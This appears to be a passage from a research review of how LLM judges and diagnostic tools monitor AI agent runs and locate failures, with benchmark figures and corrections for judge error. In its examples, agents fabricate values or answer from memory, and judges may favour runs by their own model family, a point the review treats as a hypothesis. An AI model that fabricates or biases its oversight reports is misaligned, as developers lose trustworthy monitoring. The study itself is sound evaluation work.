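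The results so far concern finished runs, but in *CatchBench*, Zhao and colleagues also tested what a monitor can detect before and during a run. Before a run, there are no observations and so no grounding errors to find, but a monitor can check whether the agent has tools or permissions it doesn't need. Across 1,187 agent configurations, an LLM judge reached an F1 of 0.695, compared with 0.601 for flagging everything. Position was a problem here too, because in one of the six sources the tool the agent needed was always listed first, so flagging every other tool gave a perfect score.

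To test warnings during a run, the researchers used 376 coding runs from SWE-Gym and 660 runs from τ-bench. They gave each monitor the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a run to estimate the risk of failure. They scored the monitors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher risk estimate than a successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares a monitor that uses only the size of the run so far with one that also uses how each step depends on earlier ones.

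| Share of the run seen | SWE-Gym: size | SWE-Gym: size and dependencies | τ-bench: size | τ-bench: size and dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 50% | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.612 | 0.609 |
| 75% | 0.819 | 0.816 | 0.633 | 0.652 |
| 100% | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.629 | 0.674 |

On SWE-Gym, a monitor seems to predict failure from the first quarter of a run almost as well as from the whole run, but it may be relying partly on run length. Failed runs there tend to be shorter, and the number of steps in the first quarter reveals the total, so a 10-step quarter means a 40-step run. A monitor couldn't use this information during a live run because it wouldn't know when a quarter of the run had passed.

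The apparent benefit of the dependencies also varied with the method used to account for size. With a model that assumed a straight-line relation between size and risk, the dependencies improved the score on complete SWE-Gym runs by 0.147. This gain disappeared with the more flexible model used in the table. On complete τ-bench runs, the dependencies improved the score by 0.045 with the flexible model (95% confidence interval about 0.008 to 0.082).

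The researchers had set 0.70 as the level for a useful warning, and no monitor reached it on τ-bench at any point. But these monitors used only the size and structure of a run, not its text, so they couldn't check whether an agent's claims matched its observations. Their low scores don't show whether a monitor that made this check could catch grounding errors early.

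## How reliably do LLM judges name the type of error?

LLM judges label some common types of error fairly well but do poorly on several of the types closest to grounding errors. This matters because many of the largest error counts, including MAST's figures for 1,642 runs, are based on what a judge flagged. Even a judge that agrees well with people overall can more than double the apparent frequency of a rare error. A simple formula corrects for this, but it requires the judge's error rates for each category, which are seldom known precisely.

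### MAST's judge and its five test runs

Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions of MAST's 14 failure modes and asked it which ones occurred in a run. They tried the prompt with and without examples of the modes and compared the answers with human labels.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
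| Definitions and examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The examples helped a lot. With them, the judge reached a kappa of 0.77, close to the 0.84 that the three human annotators averaged with one another on the same runs.

The 94% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because most modes are absent from most runs. The other figures imply that people marked a mode as present in only about 16% of decisions, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been about 84% accurate, with a kappa of 0. *POIROT* (2026) cites earlier work finding that strong judges agree with people more than 80% of the time on open-ended tasks, and the same caution applies to that figure.

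The test also covered only the five runs from the last round of the human agreement study, which gives 70 yes-or-no decisions across 14 modes. The published precision, recall and F1 match 10 correct flags, 2 false ones and 3 misses. These counts are a reconstruction and would give an accuracy of 93% instead of the reported 94%, but with five runs the real counts must be about as small. A recall of 10 out of 13 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 95%. Thirteen cases across 14 modes also average less than one per mode, which is too few to show which modes the judge recognises.

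### How such a judge distorts a count

To see what the judge does to a count, we need its specificity, the share of absent modes that it correctly leaves unflagged. Cemri and colleagues don't report this, but it follows from the other figures. Let π be the share of decisions in which the mode is really present. Then

misses = (1 − 0.77) × π = 0.230π,

false flags = 0.77π × (1 − 0.833)/0.833 = 0.154π.

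Misses and false flags together make up 0.384π of all decisions, where π is the share of decisions in which the failure mode is present. The judge got 6% of decisions wrong, so π = 0.06/0.384 = 0.156. False flags are therefore 0.0241 of all decisions, or 0.0241/0.844 = 2.86% of those where the mode is absent, which gives a specificity of about 0.97. By the same calculation, the prompt without examples had a false-positive rate of about 5.7%, so adding examples roughly halved the rate.

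A false-positive rate below 3% sounds harmless. But suppose a mode truly occurs in 2% of runs. The judge will flag

0.02 × 0.77 + 0.98 × 0.0286 = 0.0154 + 0.0280 = 0.0434,

or about 4.3% of runs, and nearly two thirds of those flags will be false. The table repeats the calculation for other frequencies.

| Runs that truly have the mode | Runs the judge flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
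| 1% | 3.6% | 79% |
| 2% | 4.3% | 65% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 41% |
| 11% | 11.0% | 23% |
| 25% | 21.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 39.9% | 4% |

The judge overestimates the frequency of failure modes that occur in fewer than about 11% of runs and underestimates the frequency of more common ones, so the modes look more evenly distributed than they are. If its false flags occur independently, a run with none of the 14 failures has a 33% chance of receiving at least one failure label.

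All of this assumes that the pooled error rates apply to every mode, which is almost certainly false. Cemri and colleagues found that some modes with similar symptoms tended to appear together, with correlations of up to 0.63, and they warn that an automatic judge may confuse them. The judge would then wrongly flag a mode that resembles a common one more often than average, and might almost never wrongly flag a mode with distinctive symptoms.

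### Correcting a measured share

If the judge's error rates are known, the true share can be recovered from the measured one. With q for the share of runs the judge flags, r for its recall and f for its false-positive rate (1 minus the specificity), the true share p satisfies q = rp + f(1 − p), which gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

For the mode above, this gives (0.0434 − 0.0286)/(0.77 − 0.0286) = 0.02, the correct value. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

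The correction formula works well for common errors and badly for rare ones. If MAST's runs received three labels each on average, information withholding, which makes up 0.85% of the labels, would have been flagged in about 2.6% of runs. That is below the pooled false-positive rate, so the corrected share is −0.4%, which is impossible. Either nearly all of these flags were false positives or the pooled rate is wrong for this mode, and we can't determine which from the formula.

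The judge's error rates are also uncertain. If it raised 2 false flags in 57 opportunities, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is about 0.4% to 12%. The true rate of a mode flagged in 4.3% of runs could then be between zero and about 5%.

The judge tested by Badave and colleagues shows how misleading pooled rates can be. It flagged "referential" hallucinations, the type close to invention, in 10 of the 224 runs. The human reviewer flagged them in 17, and the two agreed on only 3. The judge therefore undercounted the type, although the table above implies it should have overcounted one this rare. Its recall is 3/17 = 0.176 and its false-positive rate is 7/207 = 0.034, so the formula divides by 0.143. Every percentage point of noise in the judge's flags then becomes 7 points in the corrected share, which makes this judge too weak to use for correcting counts.

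Measuring the rates properly takes a lot of time. Estimating a recall of 0.77 to within 10 percentage points either way requires about 70 true cases. For an error that occurs in 2% of runs, finding that many cases means reading about 3,400 runs, which takes more than 1,100 hours at 20 minutes each. Reading only the flagged runs is much faster and removes the false positives, but it leaves the missed cases uncounted.

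### Scores for the grounding categories

In TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues scored eight models from 2024 and 2025 on each category separately. These are the models' F1 scores for the categories closest to grounding errors.

| TRAIL category | Closest kind of grounding error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-only hallucination | Invention | 0.14 to 0.59 across the models |
| Tool-related hallucination | Invention | Below 0.10 for GPT-4.1 |
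| Tool output misinterpretation | Misreading | 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Context handling failure | Ignored observation | 0 for nearly all models; 0.18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

Deshpande and colleagues describe language-only hallucinations as relatively easy to detect. But if precision and recall are equal, a judge with an F1 of 0.59 finds 59 of every 100 such errors and adds 41 false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 of 0.67 for misreadings is more encouraging. Judges are clearly weakest on ignored observations, and in the chart notes of *Introducing TRAIL*, Patronus AI, which built the benchmark, also singles out context handling failures as almost never caught.

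An F1 score doesn't show whether a judge overcounts or undercounts errors. A judge with an F1 of 0.59 might have perfect precision and a recall of 0.42, in which case it would report 42 errors for every 100 real ones. With a precision of 0.42 and perfect recall, it would report about 239. Readers therefore can't correct the counts in studies that publish only F1 by category.

An error category that one model identifies poorly may be easier for another. For goal deviation, where an agent drifts from its task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70, while o1 and the non-reasoning models scored 0.05 or less. For choosing the wrong tool, o3 scored 0.53, twice the next-highest score. The choice of judge could therefore considerably change a ranking of error types by frequency, even with the same taxonomy and runs.

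Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, later gave the whole TRAIL logs to three models from 2026. In the table, category F1 is an average weighted by how common each category is.

| Judge | Web research: category F1 | Coding: category F1 | Coding: location accuracy | Coding runs too long to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025 test) | 0.389 | 0.148 | 0.238 | – |
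| GPT-5.4 | 0.434 | 0.504 | 0.070 | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.352 | 0.410 | 0.000 | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.238 | 0.330 | 0.072 | 25.8% |

The newer models named the types of coding error much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although their scores exclude the longest logs, which are probably the hardest. On web research, only GPT-5.4 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.410 on categories without locating a single coding error correctly, so category F1 must give credit for naming a type of error that occurs somewhere in the run. That may be enough for counting how many runs contain each type, but it isn't evidence that the judge can classify a particular mistake. And because 42% of TRAIL's errors are bad formatting or disobeyed instructions, a judge can do fairly well on the weighted average by recognising those, even if it misses most grounding errors.

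Perfect scores are also suspect. Some judges reached an F1 of 1.00 on faulty tool definitions, exhausted resources or timeouts, but Madvil and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of errors in those categories.

The industrial study by Badave and colleagues found a similar spread. Their judge's F1 was 0.784 for procedural hallucinations (skipped steps) and 0.719 for factual ones, but 0.258 for logical ones (bad inferences) and 0.222 for referential ones (unsupported references). In the 141 runs where both the judge and the reviewer saw a hallucination, they chose exactly the same set of types in 82 (58%). The judge found 4 of the 19 logical hallucinations that the reviewer had marked in those runs. Only its counts of procedural and factual hallucinations are usable as a first estimate.

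### High agreement on debate failures

The best published agreement with human labels comes from Pitre and colleagues' study of multi-agent debates. Their software labels short descriptions of each run's errors. On 200 failed debates, it reached a micro-F1 of 0.91 against human labels for the six broad categories and 0.84 for the narrower labels. Models that labelled whole transcripts in one go did poorly on the narrower labels.

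Micro-F1 pools all the labels before calculating the score, so frequent labels dominate it. Given the label frequencies in the study, a program that assigned the same five broad categories to every failed debate would score about 0.77. The software's score of 0.91 is clearly better, but by less than one might expect.

The pooled score is even less informative about grounding errors. The label for misread evidence is so rare that a random sample of 200 failed debates would contain it about once. The software could therefore mislabel every misreading and still score 0.84.

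### Different labels for the same failure

Judges also disagree with each other, and the same judge can give different answers in separate runs. Pitre and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna check 304 debates for premature consensus in two independent runs with nearly identical definitions. The runs agreed on 81.2% of the debates (kappa 0.62). In the other 57 debates, one of the two answers must be wrong, so the average error rate of the two runs is at least 9%, regardless of how a human would label the debates.

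In *MAESTRO*, a suite for testing multi-agent systems, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one judge attributed a failed answer to an empty prediction and another attributed it to a wrong fact. An empty answer isn't a grounding error, but a wrong fact may well be one, so a count of grounding errors could depend on which judge labeled the run.

When models name the problems themselves, their categories don't fit neatly into a fixed taxonomy either. In *Agentic CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5 and the open model OSS-120B described recurring problems in TRAIL's web-research runs, and the researchers matched these to TRAIL's categories. GPT-5's "faulty or superficial parsing" of source content, which led to wrong values or miscounts, closely matches tool output misinterpretation. But OSS-120B grouped misused arguments with wrongly chosen tools, which fits tool selection errors and only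 partly overlaps with tool-related hallucination. It also described a failure to handle missing files, which partly matches both misinterpretation and context handling. A count of grounding errors would be too high if it included either of these OSS-120B categories and too low if it left them out.

Some apparent mistakes by judges are problems with the human labels. Madvil and colleagues describe a TRAIL run in which the agent skipped its search tool and answered from memory. The annotators labelled this as both goal deviation and non-compliance with instructions, two categories with nearly the same definition, and one of their notes mentions that the output was fabricated. A judge could reasonably call the step a hallucination, but that would match neither label. Madvil and colleagues also found annotations whose written justification contradicts the text they refer to. Their software competes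 on this benchmark, so they have some interest in finding fault with its labels, but the examples they print clearly show the overlap.

Even with careful labels, disagreement among experts would limit a judge's measured accuracy. Experts often disagree about whether a conversation is grounded, as they did in the puzzle study by Sun and colleagues, so a judge that matched one expert's labels perfectly would get a mediocre score against another's.

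### The judge's instructions

How often a judge flags errors depends partly on its prompt. *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark of general digital agents, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to assign error codes to failed runs. The prompt instructed the model to include every category that even partially matched the failure and to reply with only the codes. Counting partial matches catches more real errors but also produces more false flags. If it raised a judge's recall to 0.90 and its false-positive rate to 10%, the judge would flag 11.6% of runs for an error that only 2% contained.

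The judge used the "other" option in fewer than 0.5% of runs. A judge told to accept partial matches will seldom need that option, so the low rate might not mean that the taxonomy covers nearly everything.

The *CocoaBench* judge also received very little of what the agents had seen. The researchers cut most observations to 600 characters and lists of web-page elements to 400, and removed all screenshots. The judge had the expected answer, so it could detect when an agent gave a wrong price. But if the page was long, the text showing the price would often have been cut, so the judge could not determine whether the agent had misread the price, invented it or copied it from a page that was itself wrong.

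Changing the judge model while keeping the prompt creates a different problem. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) keeps MAST's prompt, definitions and examples but replaces o1 with GPT-5 mini. The new judge flagged coordination failures in 67.8% of conversations between small models before training and 62.0% after. The rate for verification failures fell from 58.8% to 53.5%, while the rate for specification and design failures stayed at 88%.

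If o1's false-positive rate applied to each of the five modes in that last category, the judge would wrongly flag at least one mode in about 13% of the conversations that had none. The 88% is far too high to come from such errors. Either the small models do fail this often, or GPT-5 mini applies the definitions more loosely than o1 did, and only human labels could show which.

The falls of 5 to 6 points are easier to interpret. If a judge's error rates stay the same before and after training, its errors make a real improvement look smaller but can't create a false one, apart from sampling noise. This holds only if training doesn't change how the agents write, because a judge may be more lenient on tidy messages. The study also directly measures whether the agents shared particular private facts, which doesn't depend on how a judge applies the label "information withholding".

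Narrower definitions might make judges more consistent on grounding errors. *ToolHACE* (2026) is a dataset for checking an agent's answer against the tool response it is based on. It has separate categories for answers that contradict a value in the response, add unsupported content, leave out something the user asked for, or refer to an action that no available tool can perform. The first three correspond roughly to misreading, invention and ignored observation, and a labeller can check each one without deciding what caused a long run to fail.

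Drawing the boundaries between error types still takes some judgement. Accurate background knowledge counts as unsupported content, and the T-shirt miscount contradicts a total that the tool response never states. Language models or programs created many of the dataset's errors by altering good answers, so these errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

### Do judges favour their own model family?

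A judge might be more lenient towards runs by models from the same company. This would matter for MAST, because OpenAI's o1 labelled all 1,642 of its runs, and 919 of those came from OpenAI models.

Suppose a failure mode occurs in 20% of runs for every model family, but the judge catches 70% of cases in its own family's runs and 85% in the others. With the false-positive rate from above, it would flag 16.3% of its own family's runs and 19.3% of the others. Its family's failure rate would appear 3 percentage points lower even though the true rates are equal.

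TRAIL allows a rough check of whether judges overlook errors made by their own model family, because OpenAI's o3-mini produced the web-research runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the coding runs. If they do, GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 should be smaller on the web-research runs than on the coding runs. In the scores from Madvil and colleagues, its lead in category F1 is 0.082 on web research and 0.094 on coding. The 0.012 difference is in the expected direction but too small to mean much, especially as the tasks differ and each judge skipped a different share of the long logs. There is no sign of a large effect, but a moderate one could easily go undetected.

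A test for favouritism would have models from two companies attempt the same tasks and a judge model from each company label every run. If each judge flagged fewer errors than the other in runs by its own family, that would suggest favouritism, and human labels could show which judge was more accurate. Cemri and colleagues report a single set of scores for o1 across all five of their test runs, which would be too few to divide by model.

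## What makes automatic diagnosis more accurate?

LLM judges have improved most when given specific rules to check and when assessing a run in small pieces. On the 170 failed runs of Barke and colleagues, giving the judge a log of broken rules raised the share of correctly located failures from about 49% to 55%. Assessing each model call and tool call separately made a larger difference on TRAIL's web-research runs, where the share of flagged locations that matched a human label rose from 29% to 82% with the same model. Other methods use a model's internal signals or let the agents vote, but their scores are harder to compare because the studies test them on different runs. None of these studies shows that an automatic diagnosis helps repair a failing agent.

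### From a log to a list of violations

AgentRx, the diagnostic software that Barke and colleagues built alongside their dataset, works in four stages. It first converts each log into a common format, because agent systems record their runs differently. A language model then writes constraints, which are rules that a correct run should satisfy. It derives some once, from the tool descriptions and the agent's policy document if there is one, and others at each step, from the task and the observations so far. Next, the software checks each constraint wherever it applies, by running a short program or asking a language model. Finally, an LLM judge reads the run and the violations, and names the critical failure and its category.

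Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether the constraint applies at a given step, and an assertion, which must hold when it does. If the assertion fails, the software adds an entry (k, C, e) to the log, where k is the step, C is the constraint and e is the evidence.

In the T-shirt run, the agent tells the customer at step 7 that there are 11 available options. One constraint's guard matches this step because the message mentions T-shirts. The constraint's assertion is a program that reads the number before "available", finds the most recent product-details result, counts the variants marked as available, and compares the two numbers. The numbers differ, so the log gets an entry for step 7 with the contradicting part of the run and a suggested category, misinterpretation of tool output. The judge can then recognise the misreading without counting the variants itself.

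The judge still has to decide whether this error made the run fail. It looks for the first step whose evidence is enough to explain the failure, answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the category, and may overrule the log. A constraint based on the shop's policy could also flag step 3, where the agent skipped the identity check. The judge would then have to choose between two real violations.

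The programs can contain mistakes too, since a language model writes them. The T-shirt program would stop with an error if the message contained "eleven" but no digits. It also uses the latest product lookup without checking that the product was a T-shirt. An optional stage prompts the model to remove constraints that are likely to raise false alarms.

### Which grounding errors can a program check?

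A program can check a claim when both the claim and the observation can be expressed as numbers, identifiers or flags. When the check depends on what a text means, a model has to read the text.

| What the agent does | What the check involves | Program or model |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounts the available shirts | Counting the flags | Program |
| Makes up an order number | Searching earlier messages and results for it | Program |
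| Orders a shirt listed as unavailable | Looking up the shirt's flag | Program |
| Says that the shirts are organic cotton | Deciding whether anything in the description supports this | Usually a model |
| Misreads a paragraph of the returns policy | Comparing the meaning of two texts | Model |
| Asks for something the customer has already explained | Recognising that the earlier message answers the question | Model |

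The first three rows cover a misreading, an invention and an ignored observation. Programs can therefore catch every kind of grounding error if the data are structured enough, but data on the open web rarely are.

Barke and colleagues give one example of a constraint that needs a model to check it. Before cancelling or changing an order, the agent must describe the change and get the customer's agreement. The checking model marks each of three criteria as clearly met, clearly broken or unclear, and ignores the unclear ones. This reduces false alarms but misses errors that are only probable.

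### How much does the log add?

The table gives GPT-5's accuracy in percent, averaged over three attempts. In each cell, the first number is for the critical step and the second is for its category. The last row is the average across sources, weighted by each source's number of runs.

| Runs | Judge alone | With the log | With the checklist | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop (39) | 29.9 / 30.8 | 42.7 / 43.6 | 30.8 / 29.9 | 39.3 / 47.0 |
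| Cloud incidents (42) | 80.2 / 58.7 | 81.7 / 59.5 | 82.5 / 62.7 | 80.2 / 59.5 |
| Web and files (44) | 32.6 / 35.6 | 34.1 / 41.7 | 32.6 / 37.1 | 35.6 / 42.4 |
| Earlier datasets (45) | 51.9 / 46.7 | 61.5 / 55.6 | 55.6 / 51.9 | 61.5 / 59.3 |
| All 170 | 49 / 43 | 55 / 50 | 51 / 46 | 54 / 52 |

With the log alone, the judge found the right step in about 11 more of the 170 runs and the right category in about 12 more. The log helped most in the shop, which has a written policy and structured results, and in the runs from earlier datasets. In the web-and-file runs, it barely changed the share of exact matches, but the wrong answers were closer to the labelled step. With both the log and the checklist, the average distance fell from 22.5 steps to 12.4.

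These gains are much smaller than the 75% average improvement in the paper's abstract. That figure is a relative gain over a judge that uses a modified Who&When prompt. In the shop, for example, the modified judge found the step in 18.8% of runs and AgentRx in 42.7%. Compared with the judge alone in the table, the best version of AgentRx for each source has an average relative gain of about 19%, or 7 percentage points, so much of the 75% comes from a better basic judge. The 19% also slightly overstates the gain, because it uses the best of several versions for each source. The best version for the cloud incidents has no violation log.

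The results for grounding errors are mixed. In the shop, adding the log to the checklist raised the share of misreadings that the judge labelled correctly from 67% to 100%, based on 8 runs judged three times each. These figures measure only recall, so they don't show how often the judge called other errors misreadings. With or without the log, the judge always mislabelled the shop's single invention and the 13 failures where the agent lacked information from the user.

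A real violation can also point the judge to the wrong step. In the run where the coordinating agent assumed a PDF had downloaded, the correct label was invention, but AgentRx picked out a safety block at step 51, long after the mistake.

The benefit also varies with the model. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the log and checklist together raised step accuracy from 29.1% to 34.2% in the shop and from 61.9% to 69.8% on the cloud incidents, but made little difference elsewhere. Cost is probably not a serious obstacle, since a cheaper version that writes all its constraints at once costs about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

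### Judging each span separately

Madvil and colleagues divide a trace into parts instead of adding a log to it. A TRAIL trace is a tree in which an agent's span contains the spans of its model calls, tool calls and any agents working under it. At the bottom of the tree, a judge scores each model call from 1 to 5 for following instructions and for sound reasoning, and each tool call for doing what the agent called it to do. A span fails if a score is below a set threshold, and by default every span that contains it fails too.

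Some errors are visible only across many spans, so the judge also examines all the spans nested under an agent. It scores whether the agent kept to its plan, whether its tools covered the task, whether it repeated calls needlessly, and whether its final answer was complete. A language model then maps the low scores to TRAIL's categories.

The next table compares this framework, which uses GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.4 reading whole traces, the best judge from the original 2025 test, and AgentCompass, an earlier system that analyses traces in several stages.

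| Method | Web research: location | Web research: category F1 | Web research: joint | Coding: location | Coding: category F1 | Coding: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 0.546 | 0.389 | 0.183 | 0.238 | 0.148 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 0.292 | 0.434 | 0.146 | 0.070 | 0.504 | 0.014 |
| AgentCompass | 0.657 | 0.309 | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 0.823 | 0.547 | 0.616 | 0.860 | 0.698 | 0.638 |

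The second and fourth rows use the same model, so the large gains in location accuracy must come mostly from how the framework divides the work. The framework also handles the long traces that GPT-5.4 couldn't process whole. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method, not the model's ability. Their test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they ran the framework with only one model, and a much weaker one might fail to judge even a single span.

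Madvil and colleagues define location accuracy as the share of flagged spans that match a labelled error span, which makes it a form of precision. A method that flagged only the most obvious errors could score well on it while missing all the others. Category F1 does penalise missed errors, and the gains on it are smaller.

The framework's most encouraging result for grounding errors is an F1 of 0.58 on context handling failures, the TRAIL category closest to ignored observations. The best judge in the 2025 test scored 0.18.

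The written explanations seem less reliable than the scores. In the run where an agent invented two numbers from a YouTube video, the check on the whole agent correctly labels the answer as fabricated. The check on the final model call also gives a low score, 2 out of 5, but its explanation describes the two values as correctly represented, so a developer who read only that explanation would miss the error.

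### One check for each kind of failure

AgentScope, which Bi and colleagues published in September 2026, also breaks the diagnosis into smaller questions. It first turns the run into a graph whose edges show which steps depend on which. Each node holds a short structured summary of one step, covering its purpose, reasoning, action, and signals such as missing information. AgentScope then checks separately for each of its ten failure modes, usually by giving a language model the relevant summaries and a narrow question. It keeps every suspected failure with its evidence, and a final judge chooses the one that best explains the bad outcome.

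Two of the checks concern grounding. One looks for outputs that mention earlier information or tool results missing from the parts of the run it searches, which would catch many fabrications. The other looks for information the agent overlooked, but it starts from steps where the agent claims something is missing, so an agent that silently ignores a result might never trigger it.

Bi and colleagues compared AgentScope with the whole-log and step-by-step judges from the original Who&When study. The table lists the better of those two judges first and AgentScope second. Each figure is the percentage of runs in which the method identified the exact step without being given the correct answer to the task.

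| Model | AgentErrata (303 runs) | Who&When, generated systems (126) | Who&When, Magentic-One (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.9 / 30.0 | 16.7 / 28.6 | 17.2 / 22.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.3 / 31.4 | 25.4 / 25.4 | 24.1 / 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8 / 35.0 | 34.1 / 36.5 | 15.5 / 25.9 |

AgentScope clearly helped GPT-4o but did not improve GPT-5.1's results on Who&When. Bi and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the failure with the largest effect, and many of its answers with GPT-5.1 fall later in the same chain of errors. This explanation is plausible, but it also means Who&When can't show whether those later answers are useful.

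The large gains on AgentErrata are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers made that dataset by injecting faults from the same ten categories that AgentScope checks for, which gives AgentScope a considerable advantage over a general prompt. AgentScope also named the right category in 43.6% of these runs with GPT-4o, compared with 20.6% for a judge that had the taxonomy in its prompt. But the score counts a run as correct if any proposed category matches the label, which favours methods that propose several.

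The paper's introduction reports that AgentScope is up to 77.78% accurate on Who&When, but a prediction counts as correct if it is within three steps of the right one. In a ten-step run, as many as seven steps can count as correct. A plain GPT-5.1 judge that read the whole log scored slightly higher, at 79.4%.

AgentScope is also slow on long runs. In a sample of 20, it took about 25 seconds and 7 model calls for a four-step run, but about 750 seconds and 242 calls for a 120-step run.

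### Using a model's internal signals

*ReCast* trains a small network to recognise faulty steps from the internal activations of a larger model. It passes each run through Qwen3.5-27B, averages the activations for each step, and keeps the layers that best separate faulty steps from others. It also measures how far each step departs from the average step in successful runs. The training set has 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs, with step labels that come mostly from language models. On Who&When, *ReCast* found the labelled step in 45.4% of the runs from generated systems and 33.3% of the Magentic-One runs. CHIEF, which has a language model build a causal graph of the log, came second on the same runs with 39.8% and 24.1%. The difference on Magentic-One is about five runs out of 58. Accuracy rose to 91.4% on *Who&When Pro*, but the network had trained on other runs from that dataset,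 and the dataset's inserted errors can be easy to recognise.

Labels that mark the faulty step are expensive, so *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that starts from a collection of failed runs without them. Most steps in these runs are ordinary, so SOAP finds the main patterns in the steps' activations and gives a high error score to a step that fits a chosen group of these patterns poorly. A later step often looks worse than the mistake that caused it, so SOAP also passes part of the later step's score back to the earlier steps that the model's attention links it to. The researchers used 30% of the runs as the unlabelled collection and 50% for testing. They used the remaining 20%, with step labels, to choose SOAP's settings, so the method still needs some labels. With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the faulty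 step in 47.6% of the test runs from generated systems and 34.5% of those from Magentic-One, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the best prompted method using the same model. Passing scores back accounted for 8.5 points of the first result but only about 1 point of the second.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, need no step labels and no further training. They compare two versions of the same model: π*, which has gone through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), and π_ref, the version before it. For an action a in situation s, they define the progress advantage as

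A(s, a) = β × log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)),

where β is a positive constant from the training objective. If training lowered an action's probability from 0.4 to 0.2, the logarithm is −0.69, which suggests a poor move. For a perfectly trained model, the formula gives exactly how much better the action is than the model's average choice. Real models only approximate this. Oh and colleagues report that on Who&When the score comes close to the step accuracy of a method trained specifically for the task.

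ReCast's 45.4% and SOAP's 47.6% don't show which method is better. The first comes from 124 runs, and the second from a random half of nearly the same set after tuning on another fifth of it. The models also differ, which can change scores a great deal. CHIEF scored 39.8% on the generated systems with DeepSeek V4 Flash in *ReCast*, but 28.6% with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B in Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' tests.

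These studies also leave out the strongest prompted judges available at the end of 2026. AgentScope's gain on Who&When disappeared when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4o, so a method that helps an older or smaller model may do less for a better one.

### Agents that judge one another

In *POIROT*, the agents that carried out a task also work out which agent or other component caused its failure. A language model first lists the components that could be at fault, including agents, software, hardware and people. Each agent then reviews its own part in the run and reports anything suspicious. In the full procedure, the agents next read one another's reports, question each other and vote privately, and a weighted count of the votes gives the result. The researchers tested this with three language models on 121 Who&When runs and on a new benchmark with injected faults in a rehabilitation system and a trading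 system, which gave nine combinations of model and test. The full procedure beat a single LLM judge in eight of the nine. A version without the shared reports and questioning beat the judge in all nine, by up to 50 percentage points. These scores are for naming the agent or component at fault, not the step, so they can't be compared with the step accuracies above.

Sharing the reports led the agents to blame the same culprit, often wrongly. Agents also agreed too early in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied. Using several agents helps because they can correct each other's mistakes, but much of that benefit is lost once they start copying one another.

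### Has better diagnosis repaired any agents?

These studies all measure whether a method finds the right step, category or agent, but none tests whether giving the diagnosis to a failing agent or its developer makes the agent succeed more often. Barke and colleagues expect AgentRx to help developers fix problems earlier, but warn that better diagnosis doesn't automatically make an agent safe to deploy.

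The experiment closest to such a test is another by Oh and colleagues. They let an agent attempt each task eight times and kept the attempt with the best progress advantage score. This raised the success rate, especially on online shopping and airline bookings. It shows that scores built from individual steps can improve results, but the experiment selected better attempts rather than repairing failed ones. Song and colleagues did raise success rates by changing the environment in response to failures, but people had diagnosed those failures.

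A repair test would have to separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of a second attempt. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its failed tasks by trying again, and 30% when it also receives a diagnosis. The diagnosis accounts for at most 10 percentage points, and any hint that something went wrong might have produced some of that gain. Flagging a randomly chosen step in a third group of runs would show how much of the gain comes from such a hint.

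Current accuracy also limits what automatic repair could achieve. In the online shop, even the best version of AgentRx identifies the wrong step in 57% of failed runs. Software that automatically rewrote that step might break something that had been working, whereas a person can notice that the step looks fine and keep reading.
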